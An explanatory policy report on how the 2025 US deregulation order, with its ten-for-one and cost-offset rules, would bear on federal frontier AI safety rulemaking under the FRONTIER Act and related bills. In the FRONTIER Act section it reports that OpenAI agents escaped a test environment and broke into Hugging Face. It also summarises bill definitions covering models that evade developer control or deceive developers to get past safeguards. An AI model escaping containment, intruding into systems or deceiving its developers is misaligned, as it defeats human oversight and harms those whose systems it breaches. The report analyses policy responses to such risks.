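# The 2025 US deregulation order and its cost offsets: what they would mean for a federal frontier AI safety rule

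## What does the 2025 deregulation order require?

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14192, "Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation", on 31 January 2025. It requires US federal agencies to identify at least ten existing regulations to repeal for every new one they issue, and to offset the cost of new regulations with savings from repealing old ones. The cost requirement creates a regulatory budget, which limits the total cost that an agency's new rules may impose in a year, net of the savings from its repeals. The order covers nearly all federal regulation and does not mention artificial intelligence.

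A frontier AI safety rule, meaning a binding federal regulation to reduce catastrophic risks from the most capable AI models, would fall under the order unless an exemption applied. No such rule appears to exist as of early December 2026, so no agency has yet had to find ten rules to repeal for one or calculate how much those repeals must save. The order's requirements for such a rule must therefore be inferred from its text, the White House guidance on it and how officials have applied both to other rules.

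### How an agency makes a rule

A federal agency can regulate only if Congress has given it authority over a subject by statute. The agency then writes the detailed requirements. Most federal regulations are made through notice-and-comment rulemaking, which the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 prescribes, according to the White House's *Promoting Prosperity through Regulatory Reform* (2026). The agency publishes a proposed rule, invites written comments from the public, considers them and publishes a final rule that has the force of law. Sometimes it first publishes an advance notice containing only questions. The Unified Agenda, the government's published list of rules that agencies plan to issue, sorts pending rules into prerule, proposed and final stages, according to the Regulatory Information Service Center's *Introduction to the Unified Agenda of Federal Regulatory and Deregulatory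 Actions* (2026).

Agencies also publish guidance documents, which explain how they interpret a law or rule. Agencies can issue these without the comment procedure because they aren't legally binding. The White House says companies generally follow them anyway, since ignoring one risks enforcement. This is one reason the 2025 order covers guidance as well as rules.

The President supervises all this through the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the Executive Office of the President. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) is an office within OMB. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA)* (2025), Congress created OIRA in 1980 to limit federal paperwork, and in 1981 President Reagan ordered most agencies to send it their draft rules before publishing them. No statute set up this review, and OIRA's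 power over regulation still rests mainly on presidential orders and OMB guidance.

The order that governs the review today is Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton issued in 1993. It asks agencies to weigh costs against benefits and, in the summary of the Congressional Research Service's *Cost-Benefit Analysis in Federal Agency Rulemaking* (2024), to make sure that the benefits of a regulation justify its costs. OIRA does not read everything. It reviews "significant regulatory actions", and a rule can be significant in any of four ways:

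- it has a large economic effect, which OIRA's public list of rules under review puts at $100 million or more a year, or does material harm to such things as a sector of the economy, jobs or public safety;
- it conflicts with another agency's work;
- it changes the budgetary effect of grants, fees, loans or entitlements;
- it raises novel legal or policy issues.

OIRA has 90 days to review a rule, with a possible 30 more, according to Ballotpedia's *Completed OIRA review of federal administrative agency rules*. The agency cannot publish the rule during the review.

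Under Executive Order 12866 alone, an expensive rule can go ahead if its benefits are large enough. For example, a rule that costs $1 billion and brings $3 billion in benefits passes. Executive Order 14192 keeps that test and adds a second one that counts only costs.

### What the order says

*Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (Federal Register, 2025) is the full text of the order. It is under three pages long, and most of its requirements are in Sections 3 and 4.

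Under the ten-for-one rule in Section 3(a), an agency that proposes a new regulation for comment, "or otherwise promulgates" one, must identify at least ten existing regulations to be repealed. The paragraph sets no dollar figure for these repeals, so ten trivial ones would satisfy it.

Section 3(b) set a cost limit for fiscal year 2025 only, which ended on 30 September 2025. Agency heads had to ensure that the "total incremental cost" of everything they finalised that year, including repeals, was "significantly less than zero". This total is the cost of the new rules minus the savings from the repeals. The OMB Director decides what counts as significant.

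Section 3(c) requires an agency to offset the new costs of its regulations by eliminating existing costs "associated with at least 10 prior regulations".

Section 4(d) applies from fiscal year 2026 onward. Each year, during preparation of the President's budget, the OMB Director gives every agency an allowance for the total incremental cost of its rules in that year. An agency may not issue regulations that would exceed its allowance, which "may allow an increase or require a reduction in total regulatory cost".

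Each of these provisions allows exceptions. The ten-for-one rule applies "unless prohibited by law", and the offsets are required only "to the extent permitted by law". Much depends on the Director, who answers to the President. The Director could relax the 2025 test by instruction, and can approve in writing a rule that exceeds an agency's allowance.

The remaining provisions matter less here. Section 4 also limits agencies to issuing rules listed in the Unified Agenda, and section 5 defines "regulation" broadly and lists exemptions. Section 6 brings back an older OMB manual on cost-benefit analysis. Under section 8, the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court.

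### The guidance, M-25-20

The order is short and leaves much open, and section 3(d) required OMB to fill the gaps. OMB did so on 26 March 2025 in memorandum M-25-20, a set of 43 questions and answers titled *Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14192*. In it, Clark (2025), writing as OIRA's acting administrator, replaced the order's loose vocabulary with two defined terms. A "regulatory action", which needs offsets, is a final rule or guidance document that is significant under Executive Order 12866 and has a total cost above zero. The offsets come from "deregulatory actions", which are any final actions, significant or not, with a total cost below zero.

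The definition of a deregulatory action is deliberately broader than that of a regulatory action. Cutting back a single reporting form can count as one of the ten deregulatory actions, while a new rule that imposes costs but does not qualify as significant needs no offset. OIRA's *Accounting Methods under Executive Order 14192* explains that significant rules impose most of the quantifiable costs, and that counting small cuts encourages agencies to make them. Revising a rule so that it costs less also counts as a deregulatory action, even if the rule is not repealed.

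M-25-20 also changes when an agency must meet the ten-for-one requirement. Under the order's wording, an agency has to name ten regulations for repeal when it first proposes a rule. The guidance counts only final actions, and an agency should have issued ten deregulatory actions for each regulatory one by the end of the fiscal year. This makes a proposal easier to publish but requires more work in the end, because finishing ten repeals, each of which may need its own notice and comment, is much more work than naming them.

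Clark gave no figure for "significantly less than zero". The amount would vary by agency, and agencies were to use their savings from fiscal year 2017, made under a similar earlier order, as a benchmark.

Memorandum M-25-20 covers section 3 of the order, for fiscal year 2025 "and beyond". In it, OMB promised separate guidance on section 4, which contains the allowances, as part of its request to agencies for their fall 2025 Agenda entries. As of early December 2026, OMB appears not to have replaced the memorandum or published guidance on section 4. M-25-20 is therefore still the fullest official account of how the order works, although it gives the least detail on the allowances, which are the part that would apply to any future rule.

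### Does every year have to end below zero?

The order requires the total incremental cost of all new regulations to be significantly less than zero for fiscal year 2025, but summaries often omit the year. *Behind the $211.8 Billion* (2026), a commentary from George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center, opens by describing the requirement without giving a year, and Legis1, a political news and data service, also leaves it out. If the requirement applied every year, no agency could end a year having added to the net cost of regulation, and a costly AI rule would always need savings larger than its cost.

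Section 3(b) of the order sets the below-zero test only for fiscal year 2025, and section 4(d) then provides for allowances that can be positive. The Environmental Protection Agency's *Executive Order 14192*, a page for the companies and people the agency regulates, likewise gives the below-zero test for 2025 and the OMB allowance for 2026 onwards. The Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *Trump Administration Institutes "10-to-1" Deregulation Rule*, a short summary from Columbia University, gives the same reading.

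The ten-for-one rule continues after fiscal year 2025. The order's wording leaves some doubt, because section 3 is headed "Regulatory Cap for Fiscal Year 2025", but its paragraph (a) contains no date, and section 4(a) requires agencies to keep listing their offsetting regulations for fiscal year 2026 and each year after it. M-25-20 settles the point in practice by requiring ten for one "by the end of each fiscal year", and the EPA describes the rule as applying in 2025 "and thereafter".

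This correction matters less in practice, because nothing in the order stops OMB from setting every allowance far below zero, and the administration's targets suggest that it will. OIRA's *Introduction to the 2026 Regulatory Plan* (July 2026) projects savings of $1.5 trillion across the government for fiscal year 2026 but gives no allowance for any single agency. An earlier page, OIRA's *Regulatory Reform Results for Fiscal Year 2025*, said that agencies were still working with OIRA on their 2026 allowances, which would "be released in the future" and would take account of rules that the law requires. Fiscal year 2026 has since ended, and the figures do not seem to have come out. A frontier AI rule could not become final before fiscal year 2027, and nobody outside the government can say what allowance the agency issuing it would have.

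### The count test and the cost test

Under Clark's guidance, an agency faces two separate tests each year, one on the number of its deregulatory actions and one on its net cost. An agency that fails either test must, within 30 days of the end of the year, send the OMB Director a plan for coming into compliance.

The requirements can give different results, as a small example shows. Suppose an agency issues one regulatory action in a year, at a cost of $150 million in present value, which expresses a stream of future costs or savings as one sum today. The table shows whether each of three offset packages for that rule would meet the 2025 test and two invented allowances, one generous and one strict. The third package comes from M-25-20, and the other two are invented.

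| Offsets the agency finalises | Count test (ten needed) | Net cost | Below zero, as in 2025 | Allowance of +$150m | Allowance of −$100m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten small revisions, saving $10m in all | Pass | +$140m | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| One large repeal, saving $500m | Fail | −$350m | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Ten actions, saving $200m in all | Pass | −$50m | Pass, if OMB finds it significant | Pass | Fail |

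The large repeal saves more than three times what the new rule costs but leaves the agency nine actions short of the required ten. The ten small revisions meet the required number but offset only a fifteenth of the cost. The third package meets both requirements under the 2025 standard, and the guidance lets the agency bank the surplus $50 million for a later rule. Under the strict allowance, the same package would fall short because the agency would need a net cut of $100 million and has cut only $50 million.

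In the first row, the agency has an allowance of +$150 million, so it could add $140 million of net cost and stay within its limit. Yet section 3(c) says that new costs "shall" be offset, and one passage of M-25-20 says that they must be "fully offset". Taken literally, these passages would make a positive allowance useless. Elsewhere, the guidance defines an offset as savings that counterbalance the cost "appropriately", in line with the agency's allowance. This suggests that a positive allowance reduces the savings an agency has to find. That reading seems better because only it gives the last sentence of section 4(d) any effect. But it is an inference from the texts, and OMB does not appear to have published a decision on the question.

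Even if an agency's cost allowance were large enough to cover an AI rule, the agency would still need ten deregulatory actions to go with it, unless the rule was exempt or OMB waived the requirement.

### Where the idea came from

The order expands one from Trump's first term. Executive Order 13771 of 30 January 2017 called for two repeals per new regulation and capped the net cost of new rules for that year at zero. Campau (2023), written by a former chief of staff at OIRA, treats it as the first federal regulatory budget. Agency cost allowances also date from Trump's first term. A June 2018 OIRA memorandum, reproduced in part in the Center for Regulatory Effectiveness' *Proposed Cost Allowance Submissions under EO 13771 for Fiscal Year 2019*, quotes the 2017 order's ban on regulations that exceed an agency's allowance, and section 4(d) of the new order repeats that sentence word for word.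 In 2018 the process began with agencies proposing their own allowances. M-25-20 partly keeps this approach by having agencies' draft regulatory plans inform the figures, so an agency planning an expensive rule would have a chance to make its case before OMB set its allowance.

The White House's *Fact Sheet* on the new order says the first Trump administration eliminated five and a half regulations for each new one. President Biden rescinded the 2017 order on taking office in January 2021, according to a commentary from the Daily Caller News Foundation, and the regulatory budget lapsed until Trump returned to office and set the higher ratio.

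OIRA's *Regulatory Reform under Executive Order 14192*, the accounting for fiscal year 2025, lists 646 deregulatory actions and 5 regulatory ones. OIRA counts small cuts as well as large ones, a practice it relates to "similar conventions" in Canada and the United Kingdom, both of which tied new rules to the removal of old ones before the United States did. OIRA does not trace the ten-to-one ratio to either country.

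## Which federal rules for frontier AI are in prospect?

The order limits the regulations agencies issue, so it matters for frontier AI only if an agency has, or may soon get, the power to regulate developers. For now the federal government has only a voluntary scheme for testing new models. Several proposals in Congress would go further, and one of them, the FRONTIER Act, specifies which regulations an agency would have to write and by when.

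### The voluntary framework

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order inviting AI developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to a powerful new model before releasing it. The administration then drew up a voluntary framework for evaluating such models. A White House official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House had not published the text by 10 September.

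Developers can decline to take part in the framework without breaking the law. Costs that companies take on voluntarily are hard to describe as regulatory costs, so the framework probably needs no offsets. This is an inference from the definitions in M-25-20, and OMB does not appear to have ruled on it.

### The 2024 reporting proposal

The Commerce Department came closer to a binding rule before Trump returned to office. In September 2024 its Bureau of Industry and Security proposed requiring quarterly reports from companies that were training a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations or that owned very large computing clusters. The reports would have covered training plans, safety test results and the protection of model weights (the learned numbers someone would need to copy a model), but the proposal set no safety standard.

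Its legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government collect information about industries important to defence. President Biden's AI order of October 2023 had told the Commerce Department to use that law. Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, eleven days before he signed Executive Order 14192, and Commerce does not appear to have issued a final rule since. The power to survey an industry is unlikely to include the power to require safety plans or outside inspectors, so a rule that required them would probably need a new statute.

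### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026 with two more members from each party. The bill is H.R. 9925 (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). According to Obernolte's office, it grew out of a broader draft called the Great American AI Act (*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

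Details of the FRONTIER Act's July text may change, because Trahan announced revisions on 19 November. In July, OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that one cosponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted to add language on containing models. He was also pressing for a September markup, the session at which a committee amends a bill and votes on it.

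The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts companies into three tiers. Companies in the higher tiers must also meet the duties of the tiers below.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each new or substantially modified model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
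| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending in the past 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework; pay for a yearly independent audit; register and pay fees; summarise the risks of internal use, normally every three months |
| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending in the same period | Retain a government-licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months |

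The Commerce Department could raise these thresholds by regulation but could not lower them. If developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing power, only Congress could extend the requirements to those models. A regulation that raised a threshold would free some companies from the requirements, so it might count as a deregulatory action.

Most of the duties concern "catastrophic risk". The bill defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model in one of three ways:

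- it gives help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
- it acts without meaningful human oversight and carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- it evades the control of its developer or user.

A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. The definition also excludes information publicly accessible elsewhere, lawful federal government activity, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute.

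A large developer's safety framework would have to explain how the company sets its risk thresholds, tests models against them, decides whether to release a model or use it internally, secures model weights and responds to incidents. The independent auditor would check only whether the company had followed its own framework, so a company that followed a weak one could still pass the audit.

The licensed verifier, which the bill calls an independent verification organisation, would judge whether the framework and the company's precautions are good enough. The standard is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given how likely and how large each is. The verifier would send its findings to the government and the developer at the same time. The developer would have 14 days to say what it will do about any recommended corrections, and the verifier would then have seven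 days to say whether that response is adequate. Section 5 penalises a developer that fails to respond, but it does not expressly require the developer to make the corrections.

Four kinds of event would count as a critical safety incident: theft of a model's weights or unauthorised access to them, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model, and a model deceiving its developer to get around safeguards in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it would not count. If an incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would also have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours. Fines for breaking these reporting duties could reach $1 million a day for each violation.

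The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, a provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable only on a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. No other federal official could restrict a model on those grounds.

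The bill would also bar states from adding their own requirements on catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. Its targets include the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Displacing those laws would affect how much new cost a federal rule adds.

### Other proposals in Congress

A second House group wants a federal law that leaves states more room to set their own rules. Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November 2026, the day Trahan announced her revisions. The act would require safety frameworks and incident reports, with civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling"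 for state law. The three published a discussion draft of the full text on 2 December, according to a Beyer release carried by Targeted News Service. A discussion draft invites comments and has no formal standing in Congress.

*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators from both parties might introduce an AI safety bill the following week. The negotiators were Republican majority leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described the terms, citing a Reuters report based on Senate aides and others close to the talks. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care, which would require them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of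 a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court. The draft would override state AI laws. The negotiators had not settled who would run the safety tests or how much power the government would have, and they had published no text by 14 September.

If a statute imposed a duty of care directly, courts could enforce it with few detailed regulations, and the deregulation order would matter less. But if the statute left an agency to define the duty, the agency would have to do so in rules or guidance, and the order covers both.

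A July 2026 bill published by the Office of Senator Warner (2026) deals with testing before public release and would set up an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board. It defines frontier models by capability rather than by number of computing operations, covering those that can perform, or could be modified to perform, tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. This would cover a dangerous model however little computing power went into it, but someone would have to decide which models qualify, which is unnecessary with a fixed computing threshold.

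Some advocates want the government to write more of the rules itself. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026) joined Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and others in asking for mandatory standards set by the government, "not AI companies". They also asked for compulsory independent audits and for states to keep the right to go further. This request would be harder to meet under the order, because the more a law relies on an agency to set detailed standards, the more new regulation there is to offset.

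### What happens in January 2027

The current Congress, the 119th, ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not become law by then lapses. Supporters can reintroduce the same text in the new Congress, but it starts again in committee. Congress could still pass a bill in the few weeks left, though one as long as the FRONTIER Act would have to move unusually fast.

Democrats made large gains in the November elections, and the law firm WilmerHale predicts in a note to clients, *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), that congressional oversight will increase in the coming year. That may help a safety bill, but the bill would still need Republican support, because either Trump would have to sign it or two thirds of each chamber would have to override his veto.

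### The FRONTIER Act rulemakings as a test case

If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, the duty to report an incident within 72 hours would come from the statute rather than an agency, so it would need no offsets. Only the regulations under the Act could need them. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would write these regulations, with three sets due within 180 days of enactment.

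The first regulation would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks. The Under Secretary would have to cover every topic the Act lists and review the requirements at least once a year. Large developers must publish a framework within a year of enactment whether or not this regulation exists. Without the regulation, they would still have to address each topic but could choose their own risk thresholds, with no federal minimum.

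The second would govern the licensing of verifiers. It would cover their independence from the AI industry, the methods they propose to use, the qualifications of their staff, the minimum content of an assessment and the grounds for losing a licence. Delaying this regulation would do the most damage, because a very large developer's duty to retain a verifier begins no earlier than one year after the Under Secretary first licenses a verifier with room to take on work. No verifier can be licensed until the regulation is in place. An agency that could not find its offsets could therefore hold up the strictest part of the Act, even if the Act were never amended.

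The third regulation would define when a change to a model is a "substantial modification", which requires a new public report, and when a change to a framework is a "material modification", which the company must justify publicly within 30 days. AI companies update their models often, so a narrow definition could leave many updates unreported, while a broad one could require frequent paperwork. If the regulation were late, each company would have to decide for itself which changes qualify under the Act's general definitions.

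The Under Secretary could also issue regulations on report formats, redactions and how state attorneys general receive reports, but the bill sets no deadline for those regulations.

All of these regulations would have to go through notice and comment, and 180 days is a short time for that. OIRA normally reviews a significant rule twice, as a proposal and again before it becomes final. If each review took the full 90 days, there would be no time left for drafting or public comment. But the deadlines would have the force of statute, and the order applies only as far as the law permits.

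The date of enactment would also determine which fiscal year's cost allowance applied to the regulations. If the Act became law by early April 2027, the deadline would fall in fiscal year 2027. Later enactment would move the deadline into fiscal year 2028, when the Commerce Department would have a different allowance.

The FRONTIER Act's three rulemakings are a workable test case for the order because the bill has been introduced, names the official who would regulate, and specifies what the regulations must contain. If all three counted as separate regulatory actions and none was exempt, the Commerce Department would need thirty deregulatory actions, as well as savings to offset the rules' cost. Congress may never pass the bill, however, and a successor could look quite different.

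## Would a frontier AI rule need offsets, or could it be exempt?

The FRONTIER Act's three rules would require thirty deregulatory actions only if the order covers all three and no exemption applies. The order would almost certainly cover a binding safety rule for AI developers, and it might also cover some measures that are not rules. It is much less certain that no exemption would apply, because the widest exemptions depend on what White House officials will agree to.

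### Which measures the order covers

Section 5 of the order, as published in the Federal Register, defines "regulation" to include almost any document in which an agency sets out law or policy. Memoranda, administrative orders, guidance, policy statements and interagency agreements all count, whether or not the agency followed the Administrative Procedure Act. So does a statement of "particular applicability", such as one addressed to a single company. On that definition alone, even a voluntary framework for testing AI models could be a regulation.

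In M-25-20, Clark narrowed the offset requirement to significant, final measures with a total cost above zero. Guidance documents can be significant on much the same grounds as rules. Administrative orders and interagency agreements need offsets if they are "functionally equivalent" to significant rules or guidance. Independent commissions must apply the same test as cabinet departments.

The table applies the three conditions to five measures. Only the answer for the advance notice comes directly from the guidance, and the others are inferences from it.

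| Measure | Significant? | Final? | Cost above zero? | Needs offsets, if not exempt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice-and-comment rule on the contents of safety frameworks | Almost certainly | Yes, at the last stage | Yes | Yes |
| Guidance on how to write a safety framework | Probably | Yes, once issued | Probably | Probably |
| Emergency order suspending one model | Doubtful | Doubtful while provisional | Yes | Probably not |
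| Voluntary framework for testing models | Possibly | Yes | Probably not | Probably not |
| Advance notice of proposed rulemaking | Possibly | No | No | No |

The rule on safety frameworks would be significant even if it cost well under $100 million a year, because it would be the first of its kind and would raise novel legal and policy issues. OIRA decides whether a rule is significant, and the agency should get that decision before publishing. OIRA could treat the proposal as not significant but later find the final rule significant, in which case the final rule would need offsets.

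The guidance covers rules that agencies issue in final form after noon on 20 January 2025, even if they proposed them earlier. Commerce would therefore have needed offsets for its 2024 reporting proposal if it had finalized the rule.

A rule that only sets fees or fines needs no offset. Such payments move money between parties without using up resources, so Clark excluded them unless the rule also imposes other requirements, such as record-keeping. On this reading, the FRONTIER Act's registration fees would need no offsets, but the paperwork that came with them might.

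Guidance on how to write a safety framework would bind nobody, but following it would still cost companies money. Clark excluded documents that contain only scientific research, so Commerce would need no offsets to publish a paper reporting how well several models answered questions about pathogens. It probably would need them for a document advising developers to run the same test before each release. An instruction to staff on how to judge applications from would-be verifiers could count as significant guidance even if Commerce called it internal, because it would affect people outside the government.

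The emergency order is the hardest of the five to classify. Clark gives federal public health orders as an example of administrative orders that the deregulation order covers, since they can impose legally binding costs even when they are not rules under the Administrative Procedure Act. An order suspending a leading model would also impose binding costs, possibly very large ones. But public health orders often apply to everyone in a given situation, whereas a suspension applies to one developer on the facts of one case. Executive Order 12866 defines a rule as a statement of general applicability, and Clark excluded letters about individual cases from significant guidance. A suspension therefore probably needs no offsets. If OIRA disagreed, the Secretary of Commerce could still issue the suspension, because section 8 of the deregulation order preserves the authority that statutes give agency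 heads.

A voluntary testing framework probably would not need offsets. That could change if an agency made testing a condition of a grant, loan or permit, because Clark treats new conditions of this kind as costs that may need offsets.

Clark excluded advance notices of proposed rulemaking, so Commerce could, without repealing anything, ask developers and the public what a safety framework should contain. By the time it published a full proposal, Commerce should be listing enough deregulatory actions in the Unified Agenda to offset the rule, as far as practicable.

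### The national security exemption

An exempt rule does not count toward the order's offset requirements, because OIRA counts as regulatory actions only those that "do not qualify for any exemptions". For frontier AI, the most promising full exemption is the one for national security. The order excludes any regulation "issued with respect to" national security, homeland security, the military, foreign affairs or immigration. A rule meant to stop AI models from helping people build biological weapons easily fits that wording.

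Clark's guidance makes the exemption much harder to obtain. A national security or homeland security rule must meet two conditions:

- The benefit-cost analysis must show that better national or homeland security is the rule's "primary direct benefit".
- If the rule is legislative, meaning that it has the force of law, OIRA and the agency must agree that it qualifies for the "good cause" exception from notice and comment. For guidance and other non-legislative documents, they need only agree that applying the order would be impracticable or contrary to the public interest.

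Clark attached no such conditions to military and foreign affairs functions, but a safety rule for American companies would be hard to present as serving either.

#### Is security the main benefit?

Much of the FRONTIER Act concerns security in the ordinary sense. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes weapons, which are plainly a security matter, and its requirements for protecting model weights would make it harder for a foreign government to steal them. But the definition also covers large-scale extortion or theft by a model acting without human oversight, and most people would call preventing that public safety or crime prevention. An agency could not claim the exemption just because its rule had some security benefit, since security has to be the main benefit.

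Commerce has already made part of the factual case in a November rule on AI chips, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The department argued that advanced models could support the development of weapons of mass destruction and coordinated cyber-espionage, which overlap with the dangers in the FRONTIER Act. But the chip rule is about computing power reaching companies from China and certain other countries, while the Act is about what American developers do with their own models. To rely on the same argument, Commerce would have to show that an accident or a careless release at an American company is also a national security problem.

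The Act's three required rules do not have equally strong claims to an exemption. Minimum requirements for safety frameworks have the strongest, since they would cover tests for dangerous capabilities and the protection of model weights. Licensing verifiers has a less direct benefit, which depends on what the verifiers find and how developers respond. The rule defining a "substantial modification" mostly determines when a company must publish another report. Commerce could argue that the three rules work as one security system, but Clark's test applies to each regulation, so OIRA could exempt one and refuse the others.

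#### Can a rule that requires public comment have "good cause" to skip it?

The good cause condition is a bigger obstacle. The Administrative Procedure Act lets an agency skip notice and comment if it finds, for good cause, that they would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. An agency might use this exception when a danger is too urgent to wait for comments. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan says the FRONTIER Act gives the Under Secretary "narrow notice-and-comment rulemaking authority". So Congress would be ordering the agency to go through notice and comment, while the exemption is for rules that can skip it.

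The text of the Administrative Procedure Act seems to rule out the exemption. Its good cause exception does not apply where a statute requires notice or a hearing, so if the FRONTIER Act requires notice, its rules could not qualify, however urgent the agency found them to be. An agency that had spent months collecting comments would also have trouble arguing to OIRA that collecting them was impracticable.

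The first of three replies to this depends on the bill's wording. If Congress only told the Under Secretary to follow the ordinary rulemaking procedure, it arguably adopted the exceptions to that procedure too. The Under Secretary could then skip public comment in a real emergency and meet Clark's condition, though a rule that did go through comment would still have trouble meeting it.

The second reply is that the order itself contains no good cause condition, and a memorandum cannot override a presidential order. This argument has some merit, since section 5(a) excludes security regulations without qualification. But section 6 requires the OMB Director to provide guidance on what counts as a regulation "generally and specifically", so OMB can argue that Clark was supplying a definition the President had left to it.

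The third reply is that Clark may have meant the condition as a test of urgency, so that a rule qualifies if the danger would have justified skipping public comment, even if Congress required comment anyway. Nothing in the guidance rules this out, but the 180-day deadlines count against it, because Congress would be judging that there was time for comment.

Based on the text, a notice-and-comment rule under the FRONTIER Act probably fails the second condition. But meeting that condition depends on agreement between OIRA and the agency. If they agreed that the rule qualified, no company could use the order to demand offsets, because section 8 gives outsiders no right to enforce the order in court.

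Clark's test also has the odd side effect of favouring measures that receive less public scrutiny. Commerce could more easily exempt non-binding guidance on testing for biological weapons risks, or an urgent rule issued without public comment, than a rule that developers and the public had months to criticise.

### What Commerce has done with its chip rules

Commerce has used the security exemption for a rule on AI hardware. In January 2026 it loosened its policy on selling certain advanced chips, such as Nvidia's H200, to customers in China and Macau. It now decides licence applications case by case instead of presuming it will refuse them. The rule also set new conditions, including that exporters show American customers will not face delays and that an independent American laboratory test at least a sample of each shipment.

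The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) classifies its rule as significant but exempt from the order, "because its primary direct benefit is to improve national security". This wording nearly matches the first half of Clark's test. The notice relies on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which exempts export control rules from notice and comment, rather than on a good cause finding.

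The finding may be missing because OIRA regards a statutory exemption from comment as equivalent to good cause, or because it does not insist on the second condition when it already accepts that a rule serves national security. The second explanation would help the FRONTIER Act's rules a great deal, but the first would not help them because they have to go through comment. The January notice is consistent with both explanations.

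The notice shows more clearly how flexible the idea of a security benefit can be. Commerce justified the looser policy as a way to secure the national security benefits of American leadership in AI. It published paperwork estimates, including 100 more licence applications a year, but no benefit-cost analysis of the kind Clark's first condition calls for. If officials can find a primary security benefit in allowing more chip sales to China, they could find one in requiring tests for weapons-related capabilities, provided they wanted to.

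The November rule is stricter, and its costs to companies are easier to see. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know the centre will supply significant computing power to companies based in China, Macau or certain other countries. Data centres, chip manufacturers and exporters must investigate their customers and who owns them. Data centres that already serve such companies have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule took effect on 19 November, and Commerce is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026).

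Under the reasoning of the January notice, the November rule also appears to be exempt, because its stated purpose is to stop foreign actors from using American computing technology against US security and foreign policy interests. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) also says that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the President's own forum for security policy. OIRA also works for the President, so it would have had little reason to demand ten repeals for the rule.

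In a third notice, Commerce avoided the order without claiming an exemption. It had suspended a rule extending export restrictions to affiliates of blacklisted companies, and in November it prolonged the suspension by two months. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) describes this action as outside the order because it is not significant under Executive Order 12866. That reasoning works for a short delay to an existing rule, but it would be hard to argue that the first federal safety standards for frontier models are not significant.

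These notices are weaker precedents for an AI safety rule than they appear. They all concern export controls, for which Congress does not require Commerce to take public comment, and none required OIRA to decide whether a rule that had gone through comment could still be exempt. Commerce could use the same law to control the transfer of model weights abroad, as it did in the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which was never enforced and which the November rule rescinded. But that law covers exports and transfers, and it gives Commerce no obvious power to make an American company test a model that the company keeps in the United States.

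### Emergencies

Clark provides a separate exemption for emergencies, which can involve health, safety, financial or security matters that do not meet the national security test. This exemption would suit an urgent rule after a serious AI incident. For example, if a model had escaped its developer's control, Commerce might order all developers to isolate similar models immediately, provided that a statute gave it the power.

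In most cases this exemption only delays the offsets. The agency may act first and find its offsets afterwards, and OMB can move the cost and the ten deregulatory actions to the following fiscal year. The length of the delay depends on when the rule is issued. An emergency rule issued on 30 September 2027, the last day of fiscal year 2027, would need its offsets by 30 September 2028. If the agency issued the same rule a day later, it would have until 30 September 2029.

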